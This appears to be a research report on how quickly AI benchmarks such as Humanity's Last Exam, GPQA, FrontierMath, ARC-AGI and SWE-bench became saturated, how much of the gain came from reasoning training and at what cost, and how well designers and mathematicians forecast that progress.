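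Of the five families, only Humanity's Last Exam is known to have used this kind of filter. GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 selected questions based on people's answers rather than models'. SWE-bench collected its tasks automatically, and FrontierMath relies on mathematicians to write difficult problems.

The filter probably lowered the first scores on Humanity's Last Exam by a few points at most, since Grok 2, which was not used in the filter, scored just as low. A few points make little difference to a rise of 47 points, but much more when progress is measured as a multiple. The exam's top score is about seven times o1's 8.0%, but only about four times the 13.4% that o3-mini scored on the text-only questions.

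Multiples are almost meaningless when the launch score is close to zero. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's 62.7% is about 170 times the 0.37% reported in March, but 125 times the 0.50% in the revised paper a month later. The 0.13-point correction reduced the multiple by about a quarter.

Models can also improve while their scores stay near zero. ARC-AGI-3 scores hardly moved in spring 2026, then rose from 1.5% to 62.7% by September. Models may have been improving in spring without yet being able to finish a level. If so, the later rise includes gains from those earlier months and makes the models' improvement look faster than it was.

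### What a study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues looked for features that make a benchmark last. They took benchmarks mainly from 61 documents by major developers, and 23 researchers recorded each one's age, size, format and other properties. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the expected noise. It is close to 1 when the leading scores are too close to tell apart.

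Humanity's Last Exam shows how the calculation works. In November 2026 the best score was 54.8% and the fifth-best was about 45%. The exam has 2,500 questions, and the formula uses the square root of that number, 50:

- noise = √[(0.548 × 0.452 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 50] ≈ 0.10
- R = (0.548 − 0.45) / 0.10 ≈ 0.98
- index = exp(−0.98²) ≈ 0.38

That counts as moderate, up from 0.22, which counts as low, that Akhtar and colleagues calculated from earlier scores. The leader is still well ahead, so the exam is not saturated.

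The choice of fifth place affects the result. When the researchers used the third-best score instead, only 48% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though their ranking changed little. The main findings also need some caution:

| Property | Finding | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 43% of tests under two years old were saturated, and 55% of those over five | The trend is not statistically significant |
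| Test size | Larger tests were less saturated | Size is part of the index |
| Expert authorship | Expert-made tests were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age | Crowdsourced tests were older on average |
| Private test data | No meaningful difference from public tests | Only four tests were private |

The finding about size follows partly from how the index is calculated. If the top model scores 90% and the fifth scores 85%, the index is 0.85 for a test with 198 questions and 0.56 for one with 2,500. The larger test counts as less saturated because its results are less noisy. Less noise helps rank models, but it doesn't mean that models will take longer to reach 90% on a larger test.

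Errors in a test's recorded size can matter for the same reason. The study's data list 564 questions for GPQA Diamond instead of 198. The study's recorded scores give an index of about 0.80 with 564 questions and 0.88 with 198, so GPQA Diamond counts as highly saturated either way.

Expert authorship explains little about how quickly benchmarks in the five families were saturated. Experts wrote both FrontierMath Tier 4 and Humanity's Last Exam, but Tier 4 was saturated after 14 months, while Humanity's Last Exam was still not saturated after 22 months.

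Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as an expert-made benchmark that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. They don't say which version they mean, but the long exposure suggests ARC-AGI-1. Their verdict was reasonable in late 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro solved 75% of it. By November 2026, five models had tied at 98.5%. With no gap between first and fifth place, the index is 1, its highest possible value.

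### Counting scores above 80% as solved

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, used a simpler rule, counting a benchmark as saturated once any model reached 80%. They collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported on 52 benchmarks and found that 27 were saturated by about August 2025. Most of the 27 tested commonsense, mathematics, general knowledge or reading. Tests of programming and of skills such as tool use were less likely to be saturated.

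Of the 25 unsolved tests, 15 came from 2025, eight from 2024 and two from earlier years. Even if all 27 solved tests were released before 2025, 10 of the 37 tests from that period, or 27%, were unsolved. Deveci and Ataman's own numbers therefore don't support their conclusion that models had passed nearly all the tests released before 2025.

The age pattern is also weak evidence that tests are falling faster. A benchmark released in 2025 had been available for at most eight months when the scores were collected, so models had had less time to reach 80% on it. Measuring speed would require the date when scores on each test first passed 80%.

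The 80% rule doesn't measure whether a test still separates the best models, and it doesn't adjust for guessing or faulty answers. Under this rule, SWE-bench Pro counts as solved at 80.3%, even though that is above the estimated maximum score a model could get honestly. The developers also chose which tests to report, and they often stopped using a test once their models did well on it. Deveci and Ataman left out more than 200 benchmarks that other developers and studies had used, so their 52 benchmarks are better evidence of how three companies present their models than of how long a typical benchmark lasts.

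## How much did reasoning models contribute?

On GPQA, between 40% and 46% of the total rise came in one step, from GPT-4o to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On SWE-bench, scores had risen tenfold before o1 came out. We can't make a similar estimate for the other tests, because reasoning models set nearly all the record scores since 2025, and their developers were improving many other things at the same time.

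### How developers train a reasoning model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. The result is called the base model. To make a reasoning model, the developer adds reinforcement learning, usually on problems with answers that a computer can check. In outline:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, each with a chain of thought and a final answer.
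2. A program compares the final answers with the known one.
3. The training adjusts the model so that reasoning like that in the successful attempts becomes more likely.
4. The process repeats over a large number of problems.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model useful habits without anyone having to specify them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, reports that the model learned this way to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when it was stuck. Anthropic also used reinforcement learning to train the "extended thinking" mode of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025.

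These habits matter most in long solutions. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 95% of the time. It will finish without a mistake in about 60% of attempts (0.95¹⁰). If it rereads its work and repairs four out of five mistakes, each step is right 99% of the time, and the success rate rises to about 90% (0.99¹⁰).

Chollet and colleagues found models questioning and correcting their own reasoning on ARC puzzles. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that its solution might break a constraint and went back to try other arrangements. QwQ 32B, a smaller model, guessed that the rule was to repeat each row three times, then questioned whether that fitted the rest of the grid.

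A model can also use extra computation to make many attempts at a problem. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes Anthropic's description of two ways to choose among them: take the most common answer, or have a second model or a trained scoring program pick the best. Neither method requires a reasoning model, so a score obtained this way can't show what reasoning training contributed.

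### One model with thinking on and off

The best evidence comes from testing one model with different amounts of thinking, because its training stays the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is well suited to this, since users can turn its thinking off or set a token limit for it.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the benefit as a multiple of training computation. It fits a curve relating the scores of a developer's models to their training computation. It uses that curve to estimate how much computation an older model would have needed to match a newer one's score, then divides the estimate by what the older model actually used.

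The central estimate of the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on is about tenfold, though individual estimates range from 1 to 100. With thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieves roughly half of this gain on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold gain would consist of about a threefold gain from training and another threefold gain from thinking (√10 ≈ 3.2). Comparing the model with thinking on and off measures only the second part, which is probably about half of what reasoning models added.

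This split depends on the assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Epoch AI considers that plausible because Anthropic calls the newer model an upgraded version of the older one. If Anthropic also made other improvements, the estimate overstates how much reasoning training contributed.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best-known GPQA score, 84.8%, reflects more than the effect of extended thinking. R&D World lists it as a result of parallel computation, and *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a LessWrong post, explains that Anthropic generated 256 responses and used a trained scorer to pick the best. The same method raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, from 61.3% to 80.0%.

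Thinking helps much less on some tasks. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.8% with thinking off and 93.2% with it on. The score without thinking left little room for improvement, and following an instruction also takes fewer steps than solving a mathematics problem.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that the benefit of reasoning can depend on the harness. Raising reasoning effort from none to the maximum added 27.5 points with ARC Prize's Standard harness, but only about 2 with OpenAI's memory features. Setting reasoning effort to none doesn't undo Astra's training, and it still lets the model write notes between moves, so it doesn't remove all step-by-step work.

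Reasoning models tend to gain less from each additional unit of computation. In OpenAI's tests, o1's AIME score rose by roughly the same amount each time the computation was multiplied by a given factor. On ARC-AGI-1, o3-preview gained about 12 points when its cost per task rose at least fivefold.

### How thinking length affects scores on Humanity's Last Exam

The *Nature* version of the Humanity's Last Exam paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, sorted the answers of several reasoning models by length. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of length up to 16,384 tokens, then fell. Between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens, the models produced 16 times as much text for four roughly equal gains in accuracy.

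The fall after the peak may come from harder questions rather than from longer thinking. Models tend to write more when a question is hard for them, so many of the longest answers are probably to questions they would have missed anyway. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give a model the same questions with different token limits.

The launch scores allow another comparison, but only among the four models that Phan and colleagues had not used to select the questions. On the text-only questions, the three reasoning models (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) scored 3 to 10 points higher than Grok 2, which had no reasoning training. However, the four models come from four different developers and differ in many other ways.

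### From GPT-4o to o1

The next best evidence comes from comparing two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, four months after the first version of GPT-4o, which Epoch AI considers o1's likely predecessor. The added training probably used less than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-4o, but it improved performance on GPQA Diamond as much as training GPT-4o with about nine times as much computation would have.

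The table gives OpenAI's own results. "Vote" means that the model answered each question 64 times and the most common answer counted.

| Test | GPT-4o, one answer | GPT-4o, vote | o1-preview, one answer | o1, one answer | o1, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 56.1% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 78.0% |
| – physics | 59.5% | 68.6% | 89.4% | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| – chemistry | 40.2% | 43.0% | 59.9% | 64.7% | 65.6% |
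| – biology | 61.6% | 63.2% | 65.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 13.4% | 44.6% | 74.4% | 83.3% |

The voting results suggest that extra computation alone does not explain o1's higher score. Voting over 64 answers per question raised GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond by 5.5 points, while o1 with a single answer scored 26.7 points higher than GPT-4o with a single answer. Computation evidently helped much more when used for one long, trained chain of thought than for repeated answers from a model like GPT-4o.

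The gain was largest in physics, at 33 points, and smallest in biology, at under 8. Physics questions often involve long calculations, where checking each step helps, while biology questions may depend more on knowing a fact. The biology result is weak evidence, though, because the voting scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 19, so the gain amounts to one or two questions. Humanity's Last Exam shows a similar pattern across many more questions. On those without images, o3-mini scored 18.6% in mathematics and 15.3% in physics, but no more than 10% in any other subject.

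OpenAI reported a gap of 27 points, but it had an interest in a large gap and ran o1 at its maximum setting. In Vals AI's independent tests the gap was 23 points, so the conclusion is almost the same.

Epoch AI also warns that its ninefold figure is rough. In its curve, Epoch AI attributes all of GPT-4o's improvement over earlier models to more computation, although better training methods helped too. This overstates the effect of computation, so the estimated benefit of reasoning training may be too low.

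### Did scores jump when reasoning models appeared?

The dates of the jumps are weaker evidence, because developers were also changing their base models, training data and harnesses. The jumps also came at different times on different tests. GPQA scores jumped immediately, but on ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize found only modest scores for o1 and asked why they were so far below its AIME results. The jump on ARC-AGI-1 came three months later, with o3-preview.

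The first reasoning models made almost no difference on FrontierMath. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, but the best available model still scored below 2% in December. Later reasoning models also scored close to zero at first on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

Epoch AI compared pairs of models with and without reasoning training across its whole collection of benchmarks. On about 10% of the benchmarks, the reasoning models were no better on average. On most of the others, they were more than 5 points ahead. Their lead was large on a practice version of AIME, where models without reasoning training were improving slowly. Reasoning training made hardly any difference in creative writing or on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken.

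Reasoning models help more with mathematics than with creative writing, likely in part because a computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem but can't easily check whether a story is good. This makes the training signal much clearer in mathematics. Benchmarks also need checkable answers, so a collection of them may overstate how much reasoning models help with other work.

### What the higher scores cost

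With thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turning thinking on multiplies that by another 10 to 20, so moving from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on meant paying for roughly 20 to 60 times as many tokens.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates what such runs cost between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplies the number of tokens that models used in Epoch AI's tests by the lowest prices on archived pages of Artificial Analysis's website. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, but the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18.

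The cost of reaching a fixed score can fall while the cost of setting a new record rises, because a new record needs much more computation than the last one. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of computation falls to a tenth, but one more percentage point takes 100 times as much computation, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The fall in the cost of a fixed score is uncertain for SWE-bench Verified, where the researchers had only 21 price records and the margin of error includes no fall at all.

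They also estimated how much slower scores would have risen at a constant cost. Their method compares two equations:

- log-odds of the score = a + b × time
- log-odds of the score = a′ + b′ × time + c × log(cost)

The log-odds of a score s is log[s/(1 − s)], which accounts for points being harder to gain near 100%. In the first equation, b is the yearly rate of improvement, and in the second, b′ is that rate at constant cost. The share of the progress associated with higher spending is therefore 1 − b′/b.

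On GPQA Diamond, b was 1.30 and b′ was 0.68 for the best-value models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. In a year, a score of 50% would rise to 79% at the first rate and 66% at the second. The share is 1 − 0.68/1.30, or 48%.

The result depends heavily on which models are in the sample. The table applies the same calculation to all three samples, with the number of data points in brackets:

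| Sample | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified | AIME practice exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-value models | 48% (53) | 19% (13) | 15% (42) |
| All models | 39% (138) | 2% (21) | 23% (109) |
| Record holders | 0% (7) | 23% (5) | Below zero (5) |

The record holders matter most for a benchmark's history, but there are too few of them for a reliable estimate. Their scores and costs rose together over the same months, so an equation with seven data points can't separate the two well. Gundlach and colleagues also compare the record holders' overall trend with the best-value models' trend at constant cost. This comparison suggests that higher spending went along with about a third of the progress on GPQA Diamond. An estimate of "half" is therefore reasonable for the best-value models but not established for the record holders.

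These percentages don't measure the contribution of reasoning models. A run can cost more because the model is larger, not because its reasoning is longer. But reasoning training can also improve a model's answers without making them longer, and the calculation counts that improvement as progress at constant cost. The researchers suggest this is one reason higher spending explains so little of the progress on AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

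### Gains that came from other sources

SWE-bench is the clearest example of progress without reasoning models. Scores on the original set had risen tenfold by August 2024, the month before o1 came out, mostly because of better agents. The launch score on SWE-bench Verified also came from GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training.

Improvements other than reasoning also raised scores on GPQA. Scores rose by almost 12 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, about a fifth of the total rise so far.

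Harnesses continued to raise scores after reasoning models arrived. Poetiq reported that its refinement loop raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on ARC-AGI-2 about as much as it had raised Gemini 3 Pro's, at about $60 per task. Search tools on Humanity's Last Exam and Google's system of mathematical agents on FrontierMath also produced large gains.

Some small neural networks solve ARC puzzles without using language. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters and is not trained on text. It revises a draft answer in up to 16 rounds. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, with 76,000 parameters, learns each puzzle from scratch in about 20 minutes on one graphics card and scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1.

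These networks score far below the best reasoning models, but several times higher than GPT-4o, which scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1. Like a reasoning model or Poetiq's loop, they revise an answer repeatedly instead of producing it in one pass. Repeated revision may therefore be what raises scores on these puzzles, and a written chain of thought is only one way to do it.

### Does reinforcement learning add new ability?

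OpenAI describes reinforcement learning as teaching a model how to think productively. A different view is that the base model could already produce the right solutions and the training only makes them more frequent. Chollet and colleagues lean partly toward this second view, arguing that reasoning models work reliably only where the base model's training data covered the necessary knowledge and success on the task can be checked. But they also regard the chain of thought as an advance comparable to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

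A single score can't distinguish these views. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. The chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁶⁴ ≈ 73%

If reinforcement learning raises the chance of success on each attempt from 2% to 73%, the benchmark score is much higher, even though the base model could already solve the problem occasionally. If the base model had no chance of success, it would fail however many attempts it got, so a success after training would be a new ability.

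OpenAI's programming results show that a model can be able to solve a problem without solving it reliably. A version of o1 with extra training in programming entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants could submit 50 solutions per problem. It scored 213 points when a program chose which solutions to submit, and would have scored 156 if they had been chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. The model could write many of the winning solutions but could not reliably find them among its failures. Because this model already had reasoning training, the result doesn't show what its base model could do.

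GPT-4o's voting scores don't answer the question either. Voting selects the most common answer, so the right answer may well have been among the 64 without being selected. Counting a question as solved if any attempt is right wouldn't work on GPQA, because a model guessing at random among four options would be right at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time.

FrontierMath would be a better benchmark for this test, since its answers are almost impossible to guess. Researchers could run a base model and its reasoning version hundreds of times on the same problems. If the reasoning version solved problems that the base model never did, that would be good evidence of new ability. Comparing models from different years isn't enough, because their base models differ too.

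Reasoning training may give models new abilities, or it may only make them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. The difference matters less for explaining past scores on these benchmarks, because greater reliability raises scores on a single-attempt test as much as new ability does. It matters more for predicting future scores, because training that only improved reliability would stop raising scores once models consistently solved those problems.

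### How much of each rise can be attributed?

On GPQA, the top score has risen by 57.5 points, from 39% to 96.5%. The step from GPT-4o to o1 accounts for 40% of that rise in Vals AI's tests and 46% in OpenAI's. If every later gain also depended on reasoning training, reasoning models would account for about 80% of the rise, but that is an upper limit because base models also improved after 2024.

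| Test | What the evidence supports | Why a fuller estimate isn't possible |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 40–46% of the rise, and at most about 80% | Later reasoning models also had better base models |
| Humanity's Last Exam | A lead of 3 to 10 points at launch | A reasoning model already held the launch record |
| FrontierMath | No estimate | The problems changed, and the first reasoning models scored almost nothing |
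| ARC-AGI-1 | Up to 71 points between GPT-4o and o3-preview | The two models may differ in more than reasoning training |
| ARC-AGI-2 | No estimate | Early reasoning models failed, and later ones changed in many ways |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 27.5 points from more effort with the Standard harness, about 2 with OpenAI's memory features | Turning effort down doesn't undo the training |
| SWE-bench | None of the first 18 points | Later models and agents improved together |

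Even perfect records might not yield a single percentage for reasoning's contribution, because reasoning and harnesses can strengthen each other. For example, a model might score 10% on a test, 30% with reasoning training alone, 40% with a better harness alone, and 80% with both. Reasoning training then accounts for 20 of the 70 points gained if it is added first and 40 if it is added second. Poetiq's loop is a real example, since it works only with a model that can already write a good solution.

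Developers could narrow the estimates by publishing scores and run costs for three versions of each new model, all tested with the same harness: the base model, the trained model with thinking off, and the trained model with thinking on. Outsiders usually can't test the base model, and they can compare the other two only when the developer lets users turn thinking off.

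## What did the designers predict, and were they right?

Few of the designers made a forecast that anyone can check. The closest to one was in Humanity's Last Exam, which said models might pass 50% by the end of 2025. Models without tools didn't do so until mid-2026. Mathematicians who commented on FrontierMath expected its hardest problems to last at least a year longer than they did. François Chollet correctly predicted that o3 would do badly on his second set of ARC puzzles, but he didn't forecast how long the set would stay difficult.

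### Humanity's Last Exam: 50% by the end of 2025?

In January 2025, when o1 scored 8% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), Phan and colleagues wrote that it was "plausible that models could exceed 50% accuracy on HLE by the end of 2025". They based this on how quickly scores on earlier benchmarks had risen from near zero to near perfect.

The grade depends on which scores count:

| Conditions | Evidence | Over 50% by the end of 2025? |
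|---|---|---|
| Full exam, no tools | 37.5% in November 2025; over 50% by August 2026 | No, 4 to 8 months late |
| Text-only questions, no tools | No score for the strongest models | Probably not |
| Text-only questions, with tools | 50.7% in July 2025, reported by xAI | Yes, with 5 months to spare |

The forecast doesn't mention tools or text-only questions. The full exam without tools is the fairest standard, because Phan and colleagues measured most of their launch scores that way. By that standard, the forecast was too optimistic about the models. Leaving out the questions with images hardly changes a model's score, so the best text-only score without tools was probably also well below 50% at the end of 2025.

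Even the favourable grade is marginal. Grok 4 Heavy scored 0.7 points above the 50% mark, which is less than the standard error of about 1.1 points for a score near 50% on the roughly 2,150 text-only questions. The score also came from the model's developer.

Errors in the official answers also made the forecast harder to meet. If 15.4% of those answers are wrong and Gemini 3 Pro matched none of the wrong ones, its score of 37.5% means it answered 44% of the other questions correctly (37.5/84.6). If 30% are wrong, the figure is 54%, so a model may have been able to answer half of the questions with correct official answers by November 2025.

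The word "plausible" makes the forecast hard to mark as wrong at all. A common way to grade probabilities is the Brier score, where 0 is perfect:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Phan and colleagues gave no number, so "plausible" could mean 30% or 70%. The event didn't happen on the strict reading, so a 30% forecast would score 0.09, which is good. A 70% forecast would score 0.49, worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%.

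Phan and colleagues also described the exam as "designed to be the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". This is consistent with their forecast of 50% within a year, because if models soon mastered the hardest questions with short, known answers, nobody would need another such exam. They added that it was "far from the last benchmark for AI", because it doesn't test open-ended research.

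Later events can't disprove a statement about what an exam was designed to be. The organisers dropped the phrase from the *Nature* version of the paper, and in September 2026 they released two new versions of the exam themselves. But the phrase still appears in a revision of the original paper that already lists contributors to HLE-Rolling.

### What mathematicians expected of FrontierMath

In the FrontierMath announcement of 8 November 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues did not predict when models would solve the problems. They wrote only that they expected the benchmark "to become increasingly valuable as AI systems advance".

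The announcement did quote two winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, who had looked at some of the research-level problems. Terence Tao thought that "in the near term" solving them would take either a real expert in the area or someone like a graduate student in a related field, perhaps working with an AI model and algebra software. Timothy Gowers said the problems looked like "things I had no idea how to solve". Gowers was describing how hard the problems were for him, and Tao's "near term" has no clear end.

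Tao came closer to a forecast in another remark, quoted in *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, a newsletter article from the day OpenAI announced o3. He said the hardest problems would "resist AIs for several years at least". The blog post *Punctuated equilibria* argues that o3's score of 25% proved Tao and Gowers wrong within two months.

That verdict came too early, because Tao and Gowers had seen research-level problems, while o3's score covered the whole benchmark, including problems at undergraduate level. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored only about 10%. The post also quotes Gowers as saying that getting even one question right would be "well beyond what we can do now", but he was describing 2024 rather than making a forecast.

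Tao's forecast did fail later, when Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the corrected Tier 4 problems in June 2026. These problems are meant to be harder than anything in the original benchmark. If "several years" means at least three, the hardest problems should have lasted until November 2027, so Tao was off by at least 17 months.

Epoch AI's staff hadn't published a forecast, but the organisation's director, Jaime Sevilla, called o3's result "far better than our team expected so soon after release". Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and had no part in making the test, told the newsletter's author that he had expected such a score to take more than a year.

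These expectations look less mistaken if we count only models that customers could use. OpenAI's o4-mini solved around 20% of the problems in April 2025, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. Epoch AI measured 38% for Gemini 3 Pro that November. A publicly available model therefore probably passed 25% between five and 12 months after the benchmark's launch. Shlegeris was still too cautious, but perhaps by only a few months.

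### Forecasts about mathematical research

Epoch AI also interviewed the Fields medallists Tao, Gowers and Richard Borcherds, along with Evan Chen, an expert on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The interviews were about mathematical research rather than FrontierMath, so scores on the test can't show whether their forecasts were right.

Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake human researchers in "about ten years or so", with wide uncertainty. Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three to four years, because mathematicians would first need long experience working alongside it. He allowed that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project might automate the field within a decade. He also expected that in around five years he could explain a proof to an AI assistant, which would help turn it into a form a computer can check.

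According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own by July 2026. Its example is the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. If a single important result counts as unassisted research, Tao was more than a year too cautious. But he probably meant something closer to AI doing a mathematician's whole job, from choosing problems to publishing, since the interviewers had asked about automating most research. On that reading, the forecast is still open, because his three years don't end until at least late 2027.

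### How long would Tier 4 last?

Tier 4's designers had seen a reasoning model at work before they finished the problems. In May 2025, Epoch AI brought 30 mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend to write questions that o4-mini couldn't answer. Each problem the model failed to solve earned its writer $7,500. Tier 4 therefore went through a kind of adversarial filtering, as Humanity's Last Exam did, which helps explain Tier 4's launch score of 6%.

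Ken Ono, a mathematician at the University of Virginia who helped lead the meeting, gave o4-mini what he considered a good PhD-level problem. The model looked up the literature, practised on a simpler version and then solved the problem, all within about ten minutes. "I was not prepared to be contending with an LLM like this," he told Scientific American. The group eventually found ten questions that the model couldn't solve.

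By the end of the weekend, participants were discussing a "tier five" of questions that even the best mathematicians couldn't answer. They gave no date, but they were right about where benchmarks were heading, because Epoch AI's later mathematics benchmarks consist of unsolved problems.

Bartosz Naskręcki of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, who wrote one of the Tier 4 problems, made the clearest forecast about any part of FrontierMath. In September 2025 he told Research in Poland (2025) that "in just two to three years, the AI will saturate this benchmark", meaning that it would answer most of the problems correctly. He predicted this although his own problem has a 13-page solution and he thought that even a mathematician with a PhD would need at least a month to find an approach to a problem of this kind.

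Claude Fable 5 did so nine months later, which made Naskręcki 15 to 27 months too cautious. Part of the error comes from the test's correction in June 2026. If the highest possible score on the original version was only about 60%, a model would have had to solve nearly every sound problem to solve "most of the problems."

Igor Pak, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, expected much slower progress. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, quotes him as saying that some problems "will be solved within 5, 10 years" and that others might last 50. Wolf doesn't specify which problems Pak meant. By September 2026, 14 months after Tier 4 launched, AI systems had solved every remaining problem in it at least once. If Pak meant those problems, he was technically right about the easier ones, but his 50-year estimate for the others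 was decades too long.

Epoch AI's headline in October 2025 was that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach. This was a claim about the models of that time, not a forecast. Tools already made a large difference. Epoch AI found that ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison with web search, had solved 14 problems that no other system had.

### What Chollet expected of ARC-AGI

According to ARC Prize's history of the project, Chollet hypothesized when he published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 that existing approaches could not easily beat them. He was right. The winner of the 2020 contest solved 20%, and five years passed before a system came close to human scores. But the test had a weakness. Chollet later wrote that basic brute-force search, which tries one possible program after another, could solve up to half of the puzzles long before o3 appeared.

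Chollet's best-known forecast, about ARC-AGI-2, appears in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, published on 20 December 2024, three months before the new puzzles came out. He wrote that early data suggested they would still be a serious challenge for o3, "potentially reducing its score to under 30% even at high compute". He thought a smart person without training could still score over 95%.

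The released version of o3 scored 3.0%, far below Chollet's predicted limit. But this didn't fully test his forecast, which was about a different, earlier version that OpenAI had trained on 75% of the public training puzzles. Bouchard (2025) also reports, in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, that when ARC Prize ran the released models with more computation, they "failed to respond or timed out" on most tasks. The forecast was right as far as anyone could test it, but it was fairly safe because Chollet already had early results.

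His figure for people is harder to check because neither human result shows how "a smart human" would score. The average tester solved 60% of the tasks, and ARC Prize's 100% is for people collectively.

The same article also makes a less-noticed forecast about cost. Chollet noted that a person would solve a puzzle for about $5, while o3-preview cost several times as much even at its cheaper setting. He told readers to expect AI to compete with people on price "within a fairly short timeline". Eleven months later, Gemini 3 Pro matched o3-preview's score at that setting for $0.49 a task.

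Chollet didn't predict when ARC-AGI-2 would be beaten, but he said ARC Prize wanted to design "enduring" benchmarks. The top score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to over 90% in about 16 months. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that engineering was now the main obstacle to reaching 85% on the old puzzle format, while solving the puzzles cheaply still needed new science. The best score they had verified by then was 54%. Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% the following month, and the record was 92.5% by July, so they were right about accuracy.

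The same paper previewed ARC-AGI-3 without estimating how long it would last. Chollet and colleagues wrote that success in the games would require new capabilities, such as exploration, planning and memory, and that the format would stimulate "entirely novel ideas". The top score with the Standard harness reached 62.7% in less than six months, and OpenAI's memory features raised it to 99.9%. Those features are fairly ordinary, which is some evidence that entirely novel ideas weren't needed, but OpenAI hasn't explained how it trained the model. ARC Prize also expected models to explore far more than people, even in games the models won, but GPT-6 Astra generally didn't.

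### GPQA and SWE-bench

The designers' expectations for GPQA and SWE-bench at launch are not established, so we can't judge whether they were right. The tests' designs offer only hints. GPQA selected questions by how people did on them, which doesn't indicate how long it would take for models to do well.

Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench so that others could keep adding newer tasks, which suggests they thought the first set might not be enough. Ofir Press later advised making benchmarks so hard that even models three times better would score zero. SWE-bench did not meet that standard, since the best agents solved ten times as many tasks as Claude 2 within a year.

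### The predictions graded

In the last column, "too slow" means that the forecaster expected progress to take longer than it did, and "too fast" means the opposite.

| Date | Claim | What would make it true | Outcome | Grade and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Chollet: existing approaches can't easily beat ARC-AGI-1 | Low scores for methods of that time | 20% in the 2020 contest | Right; no date given |
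| November 2024 | Besiroglu and colleagues: FrontierMath will become more valuable | The test separates models better as they improve | It did until Tier 4 was saturated in September 2026 | Right for a time; no date given |
| Late 2024 | Tao: the hardest problems will resist AI for "several years at least" | Models still fail most of them in November 2027 | 88% on the harder Tier 4 in June 2026 | Too slow by 17 months or more |
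| Late 2024 | Tao: no unassisted AI research within three to four years | No such research before late 2027 | Significant results by July 2026 | Open, or too slow by over a year |
| December 2024 | Chollet: o3 may score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | A score under 30%, even with heavy computation | 3.0%; heavier runs mostly timed out | Right, but only partly tested |
| December 2024 | Chollet: AI will soon compete with people on cost | About $5 a puzzle or less at a similar score | $0.49 in November 2025 | Right; no date given |
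| January 2025 | Phan and colleagues: over 50% is "plausible" by the end of 2025 | A score over 50% by then | No tools: by August 2026. Text-only with tools: July 2025 | Too fast by 4 to 8 months, or right |
| January 2025 | Phan and colleagues: the final exam of its kind | Nothing clear | New versions in September 2026 | Can't be graded |
| July 2025 | Pak: some problems may last 50 years | Some problems still unsolved decades later | All remaining Tier 4 problems solved by September 2026 | Unclear which problems he meant |
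| September 2025 | Naskręcki: AI will solve most of Tier 4 in two to three years | Over half solved between September 2027 and September 2028 | 88% in June 2026 | Too slow by 15 to 27 months |
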